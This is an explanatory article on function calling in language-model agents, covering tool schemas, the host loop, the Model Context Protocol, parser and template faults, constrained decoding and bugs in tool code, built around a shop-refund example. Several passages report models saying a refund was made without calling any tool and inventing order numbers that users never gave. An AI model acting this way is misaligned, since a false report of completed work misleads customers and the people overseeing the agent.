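# Function calling in language-model agents: model choice, tool code and permissions

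## What is function calling, and what does each part do?

Function calling, or tool calling, connects a language model to other software. The model writes a short structured message that names a function and supplies values for its inputs. An ordinary program reads the message, runs the function or rejects the request, and passes the result back to the model. Developers use function calling to give models access to databases, search engines, payment systems and email. Most of the systems that people now call AI agents also rely on it to work through a task over many steps, with the model requesting an action, receiving the result and then requesting the next action.

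Function calling exists because a language model produces only text, in the form of tokens, which are words and fragments of words. Together AI, a company that runs models for developers, explains in its documentation that the model has no internet connection, no file system and no way to execute code. A model in a shop's customer-service chat can write "I have refunded your $40" whether or not any money has moved. For money to move, another program has to treat part of the model's output as a request and act on it. That program is the host, the application around the model, which in this example is the shop's support software.

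### One refund, step by step

Suppose a customer writes that order 4812 arrived broken and asks for the $40 back. The support software sends this message to the model together with the definitions of two tools. A tool is a function that the model may ask to have run, along with the name, description and parameters that the model sees. Here `look_up_order` takes an order number and returns the shop's record of the order, and `issue_refund` sends money back to the customer's card. In the format of OpenAI's *Function calling* guide, the definition of the refund tool might look like this:

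```json
{
  "type": "function",
  "name": "issue_refund",
  "description": "Refund an order to the customer's card. Look up the order first.",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "order_id": { "type": "string" },
      "amount": { "type": "number", "description": "US dollars" }
    },
    "required": ["order_id", "amount"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
```

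The definition is written in JSON, a plain-text format for labelled data. The part under `parameters` is the schema, which lists the inputs and their types. OpenAI inserts such definitions into the system message, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, so the model receives them as text, and OpenAI bills them as input.

With that text and the customer's complaint as input, the model outputs a call to `look_up_order` with the order number 4812. The host extracts the call from the model's output, checks it and runs the function, which queries the shop's database and returns a record: delivered last week, total $40, no earlier refund. The host then adds the model's call and this record to the conversation and sends the whole thing to the model again. This time the model outputs a second call:

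```json
{
  "type": "function_call",
  "call_id": "call_02",
  "name": "issue_refund",
  "arguments": "{\"order_id\": \"4812\", \"amount\": 40}"
}
```

The host runs `issue_refund`, whose code contacts the payment provider, and returns the outcome:

```json
{
  "type": "function_call_output",
  "call_id": "call_02",
  "output": "{\"status\": \"refunded\", \"order_id\": \"4812\", \"amount\": 40}"
}
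```

The shared `call_id` matches the result to the request, since a model can request several calls at once. On the third pass, the model tells the customer that the refund is on its way. This response contains no call, so the loop ends.

One small refund took three requests to the model and two runs of the shop's code. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a page in the Claude documentation, describes the host's part as a "while" loop that repeats as long as the model's response ends with a tool request. A model can get stuck requesting calls indefinitely, so Together AI advises developers to cap the number of rounds and suggests a limit of 20 to 50 for most tasks.

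### Which part decides what

The model's output determines whether to call a tool, which one, and with what arguments. The model "chooses" `issue_refund` in the sense that it generates text naming that tool. By default, OpenAI's interface lets a model make zero, one or several calls in a single response.

The host application controls everything between the model's request and the running function. Its developers choose which tools to offer and can limit the model's choices. OpenAI's interface, for example, has settings that require a call, force a particular one, restrict the model to a subset of the tools or rule out calls. Aalto University's teaching material *Function Calling and Tool Schemas* explains that when a call arrives, the application still has to parse the arguments, validate them and decide whether the call should run. As Together AI puts it, "A tool request is not authorization."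 The application also formats the result and controls whether the model gets another turn.

Developers can also choose which arguments the model supplies and which the application's code supplies. OpenAI's guide recommends not making the model fill in arguments the application already knows. In its example, a customer has already picked an order from a menu, so the developer can offer a `submit_refund()` tool with no parameters and let ordinary code supply the order number, which prevents the model from naming the wrong order.

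What happens in the world depends on the tool's code. The code determines whether "40" means dollars or cents, whether a second identical request pays the customer twice, and whether the word "refunded" in the result is true. The model has no view of any of this. *OpaqueToolsBench* defines a tool formally as a set of four things,

$$t = \{n, d, p, e\}$$

where *n* is the name, *d* the description, *p* the parameters and *e* the function that executes. In this notation, from *OpaqueToolsBench* (2026), the model's call consists of *n* and a set of arguments that must fit *p*, and the system around the model computes the result *e*(arguments). Anthropic's documentation states that Claude never receives a developer's implementation, only the schema and whatever result comes back. So the model works from *n*, *d* and *p*, and *e* is hidden from it. If the description and the code disagree, the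 model has only the results from which to find out.

### The Model Context Protocol

In the simplest arrangement, the shop's developers write both tools themselves, inside the support software. That becomes laborious once an application needs dozens of outside systems, each with its own connector. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that addresses this by letting separate programs, called MCP servers, offer tools to any host that follows the protocol.

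The Model Context Protocol (MCP) document *Architecture* (2026) distinguishes between hosts, clients and servers. The host is the application the user interacts with, and the MCP overview gives Anthropic's Claude Code as an example. The host contains clients, each of which communicates with exactly one server. Servers provide the tools and can run on the same machine or across the internet. If the shop moved to MCP, its order system might have one server offering `look_up_order`, and the payment company might publish another offering `issue_refund`. The support software would create one client for each server.

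According to the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) page, a client sends the server a `tools/list` request and receives names, descriptions and schemas, which the host can give to the model. When the model requests a tool, the client sends a `tools/call` message with the name and arguments, and the server replies with the result.

The full conversation history stays with the host, and servers are designed to be unable to read all of it or look into one another. The payment company's server would receive "4812" and "40" but not the customer's story about the broken goods. This protects the customer's privacy, but it also gives the server little basis for judging whether the refund is deserved. The specification therefore makes the host responsible for enforcing security policy and user consent.

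The current version of the protocol, from July 2026, keeps no session between requests. A server that needs to remember something, such as a half-filled shopping basket, returns an identifier, and the model must supply it as an argument in later calls. The maintainers prefer this to hidden session state because the model can see the identifier and pass it from tool to tool, although this gives the model one more value to get right.

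### Tools that read and tools that change something

`look_up_order` only reads the shop's records, while `issue_refund` moves money. Modular, a company whose software serves models, makes the same distinction in its documentation between tools that fetch data and tools that perform actions. The distinction matters because a mistaken action can be harder to correct. If the model looks up order 4821 by mistake, it can look up the right one next, but if it refunds that order by mistake, the shop has to recover the money from the customer. Reading data can still cause harm, because an order record contains a name and an address, and an agent that can also send messages could pass them on.

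MCP lets a server label its tools along these lines. The labels indicate whether a tool is read-only, destructive or idempotent (meaning that repeating a call has no further effect), and whether it reaches outside systems. By default, a host should assume that an unlabelled tool changes things, perhaps destructively, and is unsafe to repeat. But the labels are only descriptions. The protocol's maintainers warn in a March 2026 post that a server can label a tool read-only and still delete the user's files, and they tell developers to rely on other controls for guarantees (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

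### Where the arrangement came from

Researchers worked out the main parts of function calling before any company offered them as a standard feature. In May 2022, *MRKL Systems* (Karpas, Abend and colleagues, 2022) described a design from the company AI21 Labs in which a neural network picked a module, such as a calculator or a database, and extracted the arguments for it from ordinary language. After training only on one-digit sums, the system added nine-digit numbers correctly, while the language model GPT-3, without a calculator, got about 9% of five-digit additions right. A version trained on numerals got only 16% right when tested on numbers spelled out as words. The calculator did all the arithmetic, so all those errors came from what the network passed to it. In October 2022, *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) prompted a model to alternate written reasoning with actions such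 as a Wikipedia search, and gave it each result before the next step. The refund loop works the same way but uses a different format. *Toolformer* (Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023) then trained a model to place calls in its own text. The method had the model insert candidate calls into a large body of writing, ran them, and kept only those whose results made the following words easier to predict by a set margin. In use, the model stopped generating text at a marker for an expected result, outside code ran the call, and the model resumed with the answer in place. All five of Toolformer's tools, including a calendar and a translator, only read or computed information.

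OpenAI released the commercial interface on 13 June 2023 and announced it in *Function calling and other API updates* (2023). It had fine-tuned two models to detect when a function was needed and to respond with JSON that fitted the function's definition. That day, the software developer Simon Willison called the interface "effectively an implementation of the ReAct pattern" in a short blog note, *OpenAI*. Developers could use it to send email and make purchases as well as to look up the weather, and OpenAI's announcement already advised them to have users confirm actions with real-world impact. Anthropic released MCP, created by its engineers David Soria Parra and Justin Spahr-Summers, in November 2024. *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, the company's announcement, presented it mainly as a way to bring data to models, with ready-made servers for systems such as Google Drive and Slack.

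### How agents use tools now

Most tool use follows the pattern of the refund example. Anthropic reports that the vast majority of its tool traffic consists of tools that developers define and run in their own applications. For common jobs such as editing files or running shell commands, Anthropic publishes standard schemas. Claude was trained on these schemas and calls them more reliably than custom equivalents. A few tools, including web search and a sandbox for running code, run on Anthropic's servers. The model still doesn't run these tools itself, but the servers usually report a call to the developer's application only after running it, so the application can't inspect it first.

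Developers also now have more tools than they can comfortably show a model at once. OpenAI suggests offering fewer than 20 functions at the start of a turn and leaving the rest to tool search. This feature, available in its models since GPT-5.4, loads more definitions when the model looks for them. MCP's maintainers counted close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits in July 2026 (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

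The best evidence on what these tools do comes from *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute study that classified 177,436 tools from public MCP servers. Tools that directly modify something outside the model rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Stein could match downloads to only about a fifth of the servers. Downloads also count installations rather than calls and miss servers that run remotely, so the figures better reflect what developers are trying out than what runs in production every day. The increase is still striking, given that Toolformer's tools three years earlier could not change anything outside the model. Software work accounted for 90% of downloads, so a refund agent is a simple example rather than a typical one, although Stein also found fast growth in tools for financial transactions.

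### Right choices and wrong effects

The model chooses the call and separate code carries it out, so a correct choice can have the wrong effect. For example, the model may choose the right tool, order and amount for a $40 refund, but the customer may still receive 40 cents because the code behind `issue_refund` reads amounts in cents. Nothing in the call would reveal the error, and if the result reads "refunded", the model will tell the customer that the refund succeeded.

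The separation also limits the harm from a wrong choice. A model that requests a $4,000 refund on order 4812 has only produced text. The money moves only if the host runs the call and the credentials `issue_refund` uses to log in to the payment system allow a payment of that size.

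## How does a model's output become a running function, and where can the choice go wrong?

In the refund example, the model wrote a call and the host ran it. Several pieces of software turn the shop's tool definitions into text for the model, and the model's text back into a call. Faults in that software can look like bad choices by the model, so it helps to know these stages before judging the model's own errors.

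### From tool definition to running code

The serving software, which runs the model and handles requests, uses a template to write the definition of `issue_refund` into the prompt. A template is a small program that arranges instructions, tool definitions and past messages in the format used to train the model. In *Measuring the Serving Stack Instead of the Model*, Tang and Zheng (2026) point out that this step and the later parsing both happen outside the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. The result therefore depends on the server's configuration as well as the model's abilities.

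The model then generates tokens in the call format it learned in training, which varies between models. The software company Red Hat shows three such formats. For the refund, one model would put a JSON object between opening and closing tags. Another would write plain JSON and label the inputs "parameters" instead of "arguments". A third would write a marker followed by something like a line of code, `issue_refund(order_id="4812", amount=40)`.

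Next, a parser searches the output for the format its developers expected and extracts the function's name and arguments. Red Hat describes several ways this can go wrong without an error message. A parser that looks for tags finds nothing in the output of a model that doesn't use them. A parser written for the label "arguments" can pass on an empty set of values when the model writes "parameters". If the parser handles only one call per response, a customer with three broken orders may get only one refund. When a model writes its reasoning beside the call, the parser can pick up a value from the reasoning, such as an amount that was later discarded.

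The host validates each call the parser extracts. For `issue_refund`, it checks that the tool exists, that both inputs are present, that the amount is a number and that there are no extra fields. If the call passes, the host runs the function with that name. After the result is added to the conversation, the template formats the whole conversation again for the model's next turn, so a formatting error in the history can cause errors in a later call.

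A blog post from the vLLM project, vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, traces faults at several of these stages in one system. An engineer ran Kimi K2 on vLLM, an open-source serving program. Kimi K2 is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download it, from the company Moonshot AI. On a set of about 4,000 requests, Moonshot's own service produced 1,286 calls, all of them valid. The vLLM setup produced 218 valid calls. The engineer found three causes:

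- vLLM failed to pass one setting to the template, so the prompt stopped right after the user's message, without the marker that opens the assistant's turn. The model often just continued the text instead of replying or calling a tool.
- vLLM converted empty messages into a list, and the template copied the programming notation for that list into the prompt.
- The parser required identifiers of the form `functions.search:2`. When the model wrote `search:2`, the parser hit an error and threw away a valid call.

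The faults were also connected, because a badly formatted history made the model more likely to write a non-standard identifier. After Moonshot corrected the template, 1,007 of 1,325 calls were valid. Some of the remaining errors did come from the model, which called tools that weren't included in the current request, such as an image generator mentioned earlier in the conversation. Moonshot's own service prevents that error with constrained decoding.

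### What constrained decoding guarantees

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every token it could write next. Under constrained decoding, the serving software works out which tokens could continue a valid call, given the schema and the text so far. It sets the probability of all other tokens to zero and rescales the rest so that they add up to one. If *A* is the set of allowed tokens and *p(t)* the model's original probability for token *t*, the new probability is

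$$p'(t) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{p(t)}{\sum_{u \in A} p(u)} & \text{if } t \in A \\[2ex] 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the model is about to write the refund amount, and each number is a single token. The model gives a probability of 0.56 to `40`, 0.14 to `4000` and 0.30 to a quotation mark, which would begin a text string. The schema requires a number, so the software removes the quotation mark and divides the other two probabilities by their sum, 0.70, which gives 0.80 for `40` and 0.20 for `4000`. The amount is now certain to be a number, but $40 is still only four times as likely as $4,000, and the chance of a $4,000 refund has risen from 14% to 20%.

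The order number has the same problem, since "4812" and "4821" are both strings. A developer could add a fixed maximum refund to the schema, but the right maximum for this customer is in the order record. Ordinary code in the host can check the requested refund against that record before it runs the call.

*Distilling Foundation Models for Agentic What-If Reasoning* (2026) shows that a loose schema doesn't guarantee correct output. In one test, gpt-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-3B turned users' questions into JSON under a generic schema that didn't name the expected fields. Only 38% and 58% of their outputs, respectively, matched the correct answer exactly. The complete system, whose schema named the fields and gave their types, reached 98% tool-call accuracy. The two tests measured different things, so the gap isn't a precise measure of the schema's effect, but it suggests that much of the improvement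 comes from what the developer puts in the schema.

Constrained decoding works best at preventing calls to tools that don't exist. *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring* (Wang and Sang, 2026) tested Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on 100 programming problems with one tool, `run_tests`. With its official template, the model made a wrong call on 22 problems, typically by calling the function the problem asked it to write. A more detailed schema had made almost no difference in an earlier comparison (22 wrong calls against 23). Turning on the strict setting, which constrains the output, cut wrong calls from 22 to 0 and raised the number of problems solved from 44 to 61. But there was only one tool, so the constraint left only one possible name. In the shop, constrained decoding would prevent a call to an invented `refund_order`, but a model could still call `issue_refund` for a customer who wanted an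 exchange.

The constraint can also cause problems. Tang and Zheng tested nine small models on a single step, and under constraint every one produced a valid call in 8 of 8 trials. When the same constraint applied to every turn, the weaker models could never stop calling tools, and one reached 869 turns before the researchers stopped it. A grammar that also permits an ordinary reply would avoid this. A required field creates a similar but smaller problem. If the customer hasn't given an order number and the grammar allows only a call, the model has to make one up.

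Many systems don't apply the constraint to ordinary agent turns. According to *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026), vLLM can constrain the output when the developer requires a call or names the tool. When the model can choose whether to call a tool, the result may depend on the parser and validation settings.

### Parser faults that look like a weak model

If the parser misses a call, the host receives a message with no call in it, just as it would if the model had never tried to use a tool. Wilson (2026), in *Your model isn't bad at tool calling. Your serving stack is*, describes voice agents that read the unparsed call aloud to the person on the line, which makes the fault easy to notice.

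*AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues, 2026) describes a less obvious case from a comparison of coding assistants. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 28.1 out of 100, the lowest of 17 entries. Another model, GPT-5.4, reviewed each session, and 20 of its 21 reviews of Kimi's tool calls reported at least one error in parsing the arguments. In 17 of them, the arguments arrived wrapped in an extra layer of JSON under an empty name. In 20 of the 21 reviews, some tools worked once the arguments arrived without the extra layer. *AgentLens* traces the problem to the parser at OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to companies hosting models, and concludes that the score doesn't measure Kimi's ability.

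That is good evidence that the score is misleading, but weaker evidence of the exact cause. In 15 reviews, the agent kept sending almost the same arguments after error messages had listed the missing fields, so the model's poor recovery from errors probably made the results worse. Running the same model with a different parser would help distinguish the parser's effect from the model's.

Wang and Sang ran that kind of experiment on another model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. They used 200 requests from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a standard test of tool calling, and changed the template and the parser separately.

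| | Original template | Template made for the model |
|---|---|---|
| Original parser | 0 calls parsed | 0 calls parsed |
| Parser made for the model | 0 calls parsed | 196 calls parsed |

In the original setup, 166 of the 200 responses contained a call in JSON, and the parser recognised none of them. Replacing both parts raised the same weights' score on simple single calls from 0.00 to 0.96. The parser correctly rejected a format it wasn't built to read, so it had no bug in the usual sense. Changing only one part would have brought no improvement, and someone looking for the fault that way might have blamed the model.

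The mismatch also hid the difference between small and large models. The server reported no calls for any of five sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Yet the share of responses that contained something shaped like a call rose with model size, from 0% to 4%, 21%, 36% and 80%.

But repairing the interface doesn't make the model good at the task. On longer BFCL conversations, the repaired system scored only 0.19. On 115 simulated retail customer-service tasks, which resemble the refund agent's work, the repair raised executed calls from 0 to 636 but solved tasks only from 7 to 10, and the increase in solved tasks could be due to chance.

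Serving software can also refuse a request before the model sees it. Tang and Zheng found that Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer, rejected tool requests for the small models Phi-3 and Gemma-3. Their test software recorded each rejection as an ordinary turn without a call, so a simple count would have given both models 0%. Among other serving programs, llama.cpp ran the same weights, vLLM refused the request by default, and SGLang accepted it but returned the call as plain text. NVIDIA's *Tool Calling Probe Snapshot for Dynamo 1.2* (2026) counts parser and serving failures separately from model behaviour.

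### The same model at different providers

Several companies may host the same open-weight model, each with its own serving software. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* compares these hosts by sending 4,000 requests to each. In its results of 15 November 2025 for one version of Kimi K2, every call fitted the schema at 7 of 16 endpoints, including Moonshot's own two. At six others, only 72% to 76% of calls did.

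The comparison also uses an F1 score to measure how closely each endpoint matches Moonshot's service in which requests lead to a tool call. The score combines the share of the endpoint's calls that Moonshot's service also made with the share of Moonshot's calls that the endpoint made. Repeated runs of Moonshot's service scored at least 82.7%, so some disagreement is normal. Groq's endpoint scored 69.5% even though all of its calls fitted the schema, which shows that a provider can return valid calls and still differ considerably in when it calls a tool.

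Moonshot sells access to its own endpoint, so it has a commercial interest in showing that other providers do worse. But OpenRouter, which sells access to many providers, reports the same kind of variation. In *Provider Variance*, Clark (2025) announced that OpenRouter would offer routes limited to providers with measurably better tool use. In April 2026, Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* said that differences between its official service and outside providers were still widespread. It traced many earlier complaints to wrong sampling settings, so parsers and templates aren't the only causes.

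More recent tests from other groups also suggest that tool-calling scores depend on how a model is served. Red Hat (2026) ran OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b on the multi-turn part of BFCL with old and new versions of two serving components. The model scored 44.8% with both old versions and 51.4% with both new ones. Upgrading only the layer between the application and vLLM gave 43.6%. That small drop could be noise, but upgrading both components helped far more than upgrading either one alone. In AgentLens, GLM-5.1 had a tool-call score of 73 when the researchers hosted it themselves and 61 through OpenRouter, but the OpenRouter version passed more of the objective checks on the finished work, 81% against 73%.

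### The model's own errors

When the template and parser work properly, the remaining errors in the call come from the model. The refund agent could make at least seven kinds of error, and a schema check reliably catches only one of them.

| Error | In the shop | Does a schema check catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| No call when one is needed | The agent writes "I have refunded your $40" without calling anything | No |
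| Needless call | It looks up an order to answer a question about opening hours | No |
| Tool that doesn't exist | It calls `refund_order` | Yes |
| Wrong tool | It calls `issue_refund` for a customer who wants an exchange | No |
| Invented argument | The customer gives no order number and the agent supplies one | Only if the type is wrong |
| Wrong argument | It refunds order 4821 instead of 4812 | Only if the type is wrong |
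| Ignored or misread result | The record shows an earlier refund and the agent issues another | No |

*ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) measured several of these errors on 1,000 short tasks in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. Of these, 750 required a tool. The tool returned a value that differed from what a model might plausibly remember, such as an unexpected share price, so that answers from memory could be detected. The other 250 tasks offered the same tools but needed none. Soni tested 19 models: GPT-5.4-Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, Grok-4.3 and Grok-4-1-Fast-Reasoning, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-4.7-Flash, two Gemma 4 models, two Llama 3.1 models and eight from the Qwen family.

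The best model, Grok-4.3, called the right tool and used its result on 86% of the tasks that required one. Skipping the call was the most common error for almost every model, at rates from 12% to 29%. Ignoring the result was rarer. Seventeen models did so on fewer than 6% of the tasks, while Llama-3.1-70B did on 11% and Llama-3.1-8B on 30%. The two Llama models also called tools on 78% and 98% of the tasks that needed none. Size alone doesn't explain these needless calls, because every other model stayed below 2%, including Qwen2.5-72B, which is about as large as the bigger Llama.

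Soni counts any task without a valid, executed call as skipped, so a task that failed because of a parser fault would count too. Soni dropped one other model because of a template problem and suspected the parser in another case. But GPT-5.4-Mini skipped 14% of calls and Claude Sonnet 4.5 skipped 16%, both through their makers' own services, where such faults are less likely. Most of the skipping therefore probably comes from the models.

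Skipped calls can be very common in small models. In *When Agents Fail to Act*, Huang, Malwe and Wang (2026) gave 14 models 1,980 invoice-matching tasks. Success ranged from 7.5% for Functionary, an 8-billion-parameter model, to 100% for GPT-4.1 and the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. The 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 scored 14%. The researchers read 200 failures from Functionary and the two smallest Qwen models. In about 68%, the model wrote an answer in prose and never made the necessary call. In the other 32%, it tried but got the call wrong, for example by writing `database_query` when the tool's name was `db_query_tool`.

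A call can also name a real tool and pass arguments of the right types but refer to something that doesn't exist. In *StateMirror*, Shan, Huo and colleagues (2026) looked for such calls in 4,398 recorded runs of SWE-agent, an open-source coding agent. They count a tool call as hallucinated if it depends on a condition that is false at that moment, such as the existence of a file. They found at least one in 43.9% of the runs. The results aren't broken down by the language model behind SWE-agent.

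The sample contained more than four times as many failed runs as successful ones, which weights the headline figure toward failed runs. Hallucinated calls appeared in 46.6% of failed runs and 32.3% of successful ones. Failed runs were also about twice as long, averaging 30 actions against 16, which gave them more chances to go wrong. The difference per call is smaller, with about 8.2% of calls hallucinated in failed runs and 6.2% in successful ones. Hallucinated calls are therefore common even when the agent succeeds, and the data don't show how many of the failures they caused. When the agent recovered, it took a median of 3 steps and 22,400 tokens.

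### Names, descriptions and missing information

A model can't tell two tools apart if their names, descriptions and parameters look the same. If the shop adds a `credit_customer` tool, which gives store credit, and describes it as "returns money to the customer", that description also fits `issue_refund`, and a customer who wants $40 back on a card may get store credit instead. More tools make such overlaps more likely. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers, reports that failure rates generally rise with the size and variety of the tool set.

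Xiong, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Butterfly Effects in Toolchains*, measured what happens when the text about a tool is wrong. They collected 600 runs for each of four models, changed one input at a time and checked whether the model still filled in the same arguments. The models, now old, were GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o-mini, Qwen2.5-Plus and ToolLLaMA-v2, an open model trained for tool use. The table gives the share of runs in which an argument's value no longer suited the task. Its first row shows a change that shouldn't matter, so it serves as a rough baseline.

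| Change | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-Plus | ToolLLaMA-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field names in tool results written in another style | 19% | 20% | 7% | 1% |
| Parameter descriptions swapped for those of an unrelated tool | 28% | 26% | 12% | 19% |
| Wrong data types in the definition | 46% | 49% | 14% | 38% |
| One value removed from the user's request | 58% | 51% | 42% | 55% |

Wrong descriptions added 5 to 18 percentage points to the baseline error rate, and wrong types added more. Some of the errors from wrong types occur because the model follows the definition it was given. If the definition of `issue_refund` says that the amount is text, a model that writes "forty dollars" has followed it correctly, and the mistake belongs to whoever wrote the definition. Removing the descriptions of required parameters made models leave out necessary information more often. For GPT-4o-mini,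 the rate rose from 5% at the baseline to 15%. The rate of invented parameter names stayed below 4% under every change, and the researchers attribute those errors to the models themselves.

The biggest effect came from user requests that lacked a value, which the models often filled in with an invented one. Albayaydh and colleagues describe the same tendency in another benchmark, where models made up plausible values instead of asking a question. This matters more for a refund agent than most formatting errors, because customers often leave out their order number, and an invented number can belong to somebody else.

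The format a model must use to state its choice may also affect which tool it chooses. *Natural Language Tools* (2025) compared tool selection in the usual JSON format and in plain language across ten models. Average accuracy was 69.1% with JSON and 87.5% with plain language. The gain was 26 percentage points for open-weight models and 11 for closed ones. One explanation is that writing JSON interferes with choosing the tool. But the open-weight models ran through an outside provider, and provider faults like those described above could explain some of their larger gain.

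### When the tool is a shell or a code interpreter

With `issue_refund`, the shop's developers wrote the function and the model fills in two values. A shell, which runs typed commands, and a code interpreter, which runs programs, divide the work differently. Suppose the shop offers a tool called `run_command` with a single parameter, a string named `command`. Both of these sets of arguments fit its schema:

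```json
{ "command": "refund --order 4812 --amount 40" }
```

```json
{ "command": "for id in $(orders --today); do refund --order $id --amount 40; done" }
```

The first command pays one customer $40, and the second pays $40 on every order placed that day. A schema check confirms that each command is a string, but this gives the host almost no information about what the command will do. The model is now writing part of the program as well as choosing to run it. If it confuses dollars with cents in a script, the error is in the model's output instead of the tool's code.

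Developers accept this because models are often good at writing code. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026) compared ordinary JSON calls to short programs that call the tools as functions, using 14 models and 309 BFCL tasks. Eleven models, including all five from Anthropic, did at least as well with programs, and two GPT-5.6 models gained 10.6 percentage points each. But programs did worse by an average of 14.1 points on tasks that needed several calls at once. In these programs, each tool is still a separate function with its own parameters, so the host can check every call the program makes, which it can't do with a bare shell command.

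Shan and colleagues confirmed 9,595 hallucinated calls in the SWE-agent runs. A schema check would have caught few of them, because only 12.7% broke a tool's schema. Most of the rest referred to missing files or folders, or to Python packages and functions that weren't available.

StateMirror, a checker built by Shan and colleagues, parses a shell command or Python code, lists the conditions that must hold for it to run, and compares them with the actual files and packages before anything executes. On 2,508 labelled actions, 94% of its warnings were correct, and its F1 score of 0.817 implies that it caught about 72% of the bad calls. When told of the problem, the agent corrected over 95% of the calls. In a live test on 79 tasks, the checker cut running time by 15.8%, while the agent solved about as many tasks as before. StateMirror checks only whether a command can run, so the loop that refunds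 every order of the day would pass if the `orders` and `refund` programs exist.

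## What bugs are found in tool code, and how can they be caught?

The schema for `issue_refund` gives the amount in US dollars, but the shop's payment service counts in cents. A function as short as this one is enough to turn a correct call for $40 into a refund of 40 cents:

```python
def issue_refund(order_id, amount):
    order = orders.get(order_id)
    payments.refund(order.charge_id, amount)
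    return {"status": "refunded", "order_id": order_id, "amount": amount}
```

The function passes the 40 on without converting it, then returns "refunded" with the amount 40, so the model tells the customer that $40 is on its way.

No check catches the error. The host accepts the call because 40 is a number, and the payment service accepts the request because 40 cents is a valid refund on a $40 charge. The result doesn't reveal the error either, because the function's last line copies the amount from the model's call instead of reporting what the service paid. A more capable model would make the same call and tell the customer the same wrong amount.

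Engineers call a defect in a system a fault, and the wrong behaviour it causes a failure. Here the fault is a missing conversion and the failure is a refund of 40 cents. The failure is quiet because the tool returns a well-formed but wrong result. In a loud failure, the tool returns an explicit error. A very similar fault could cause a loud failure. Suppose the schema asked for cents, the model sent 4000, and the code multiplied by 100 again. The tool would then request a refund of $4,000. A payment service that rejects refunds larger than the original charge would return an error, so the developers would probably find the fault the same day.

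### What developers report

*Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (Taraghi, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) examines what goes wrong in MCP servers. It uses bug reports from GitHub, where many software projects keep their code and a public list of reported problems. The researchers collected 3,282 reports from 279 projects that use MCP's Python software kit. Most of the reports concerned other parts of the software, such as user interfaces and databases. The researchers read the 407 that concerned MCP itself and gave them 419 labels, since one report can describe several faults.

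| Where the fault lay | Share of labels | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Between the server and its tools | 31.74% | A tool returned 1,536 numbers with every fact it found, which swelled a response from about 5,000 tokens to over 250,000 |
| Between the server and the host | 28.64% | Claude Desktop couldn't start a Wikipedia server because it didn't search the folder that held the program |
| The server's own setup and environment | 27.45% | A ready-made server package lacked a library that it needed |
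| Documentation | 6.92% | A sample configuration misspelt the name of the password setting |
| Ordinary programming errors | 5.25% | Misplaced quotation marks crashed a server at startup |

The refund bug would belong to a group of only five issues within the first row, which the researchers call tool execution logic. In these cases, the tool logs an operation as successful but the intended effect doesn't happen.

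Taraghi and colleagues also surveyed 41 people who work with MCP. Two-thirds had encountered faults in how tool responses are handled, more than any other kind, and almost as many had encountered faults in documentation. But response handling accounted for only 18 of the 419 labels, about 4%. One likely reason is that such a fault appears after the tool has run, so people encounter it in everyday use but may not report it publicly. Across all fault types, the survey and the issue counts agreed fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.59. The researchers collected 10,756 email addresses but received only 41 usable answers, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

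Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers*, studied only faults that appear while a server is running. They chose the 200 projects with the most fault reports, out of 473, for close reading and confirmed 833 faults in 11 categories. The largest categories were tools (23.0%), data and schemas (17.6%), and state and configuration (17.2%).

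The tool category covers tools that never appear in the server's list, tools that run forever, and results that get lost on the way back. In one project from the payment company Stripe, for example, the tools for handling payment disputes weren't available through MCP. The data category includes a bug in a server for programming notebooks, which returned code with one character per line. A program that checked only for valid JSON would have accepted that response.

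Owotogbe and colleagues then asked 55 MCP developers which faults they had encountered. Each of the 27 subcategories was familiar to at least a quarter of the developers. The most familiar were faults in running a tool (73%) and in passing its result back (67%). In the paper's results table, the average subcategory was familiar to 44% of respondents, which means the average respondent had encountered about 12 of the 27. The paper's text gives that average as 20 of 27, but the 20 probably refers to the original 45-item questionnaire, since 44% of 45 is 20.

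A third study, *When Agents Fail* (Islam, Ayon and colleagues, 2026), covers whole agents as well as their tools. It analysed 1,268 posts and pieces of code from GitHub, the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow and the forums of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The agents were built with seven common frameworks or developers' own code. On Stack Overflow, 57.1% of the bugs were in the agent's central code, and tools had the next largest share. Logic bugs, such as a missing condition or a function that doesn't suit the task, were the most common type, at 22.6% on Stack Overflow and 30.2% on GitHub. Faulty configuration and problems with outside libraries came next. The library problems came mostly from missing or clashing versions, which is unsurprising given that LlamaIndex, one of the frameworks, released more than 140 versions in 2024.

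These samples differ a good deal. For instance, Taraghi and colleagues counted installation problems, while Owotogbe and colleagues discarded 489 reports about building the software or its environment. Even so, configuration is prominent in all three, and both studies of MCP servers found most faults in setup, in the interfaces between programs and in the handling of results. Relatively few came from a mistake that a developer could find by reading a single function. The refund bug fits this pattern. The payment service works as its makers intended, and the shop's function is wrong only because it was written for a service that counts in dollars.

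Such a fault can take longer to diagnose because the evidence is spread across several machines. Taraghi and colleagues found that MCP faults drew somewhat more discussion than other bugs in the same projects, though not from more people. Maintainers often had to ask a user for settings, logs and launch commands because they couldn't reproduce the problem.

### What issue trackers miss

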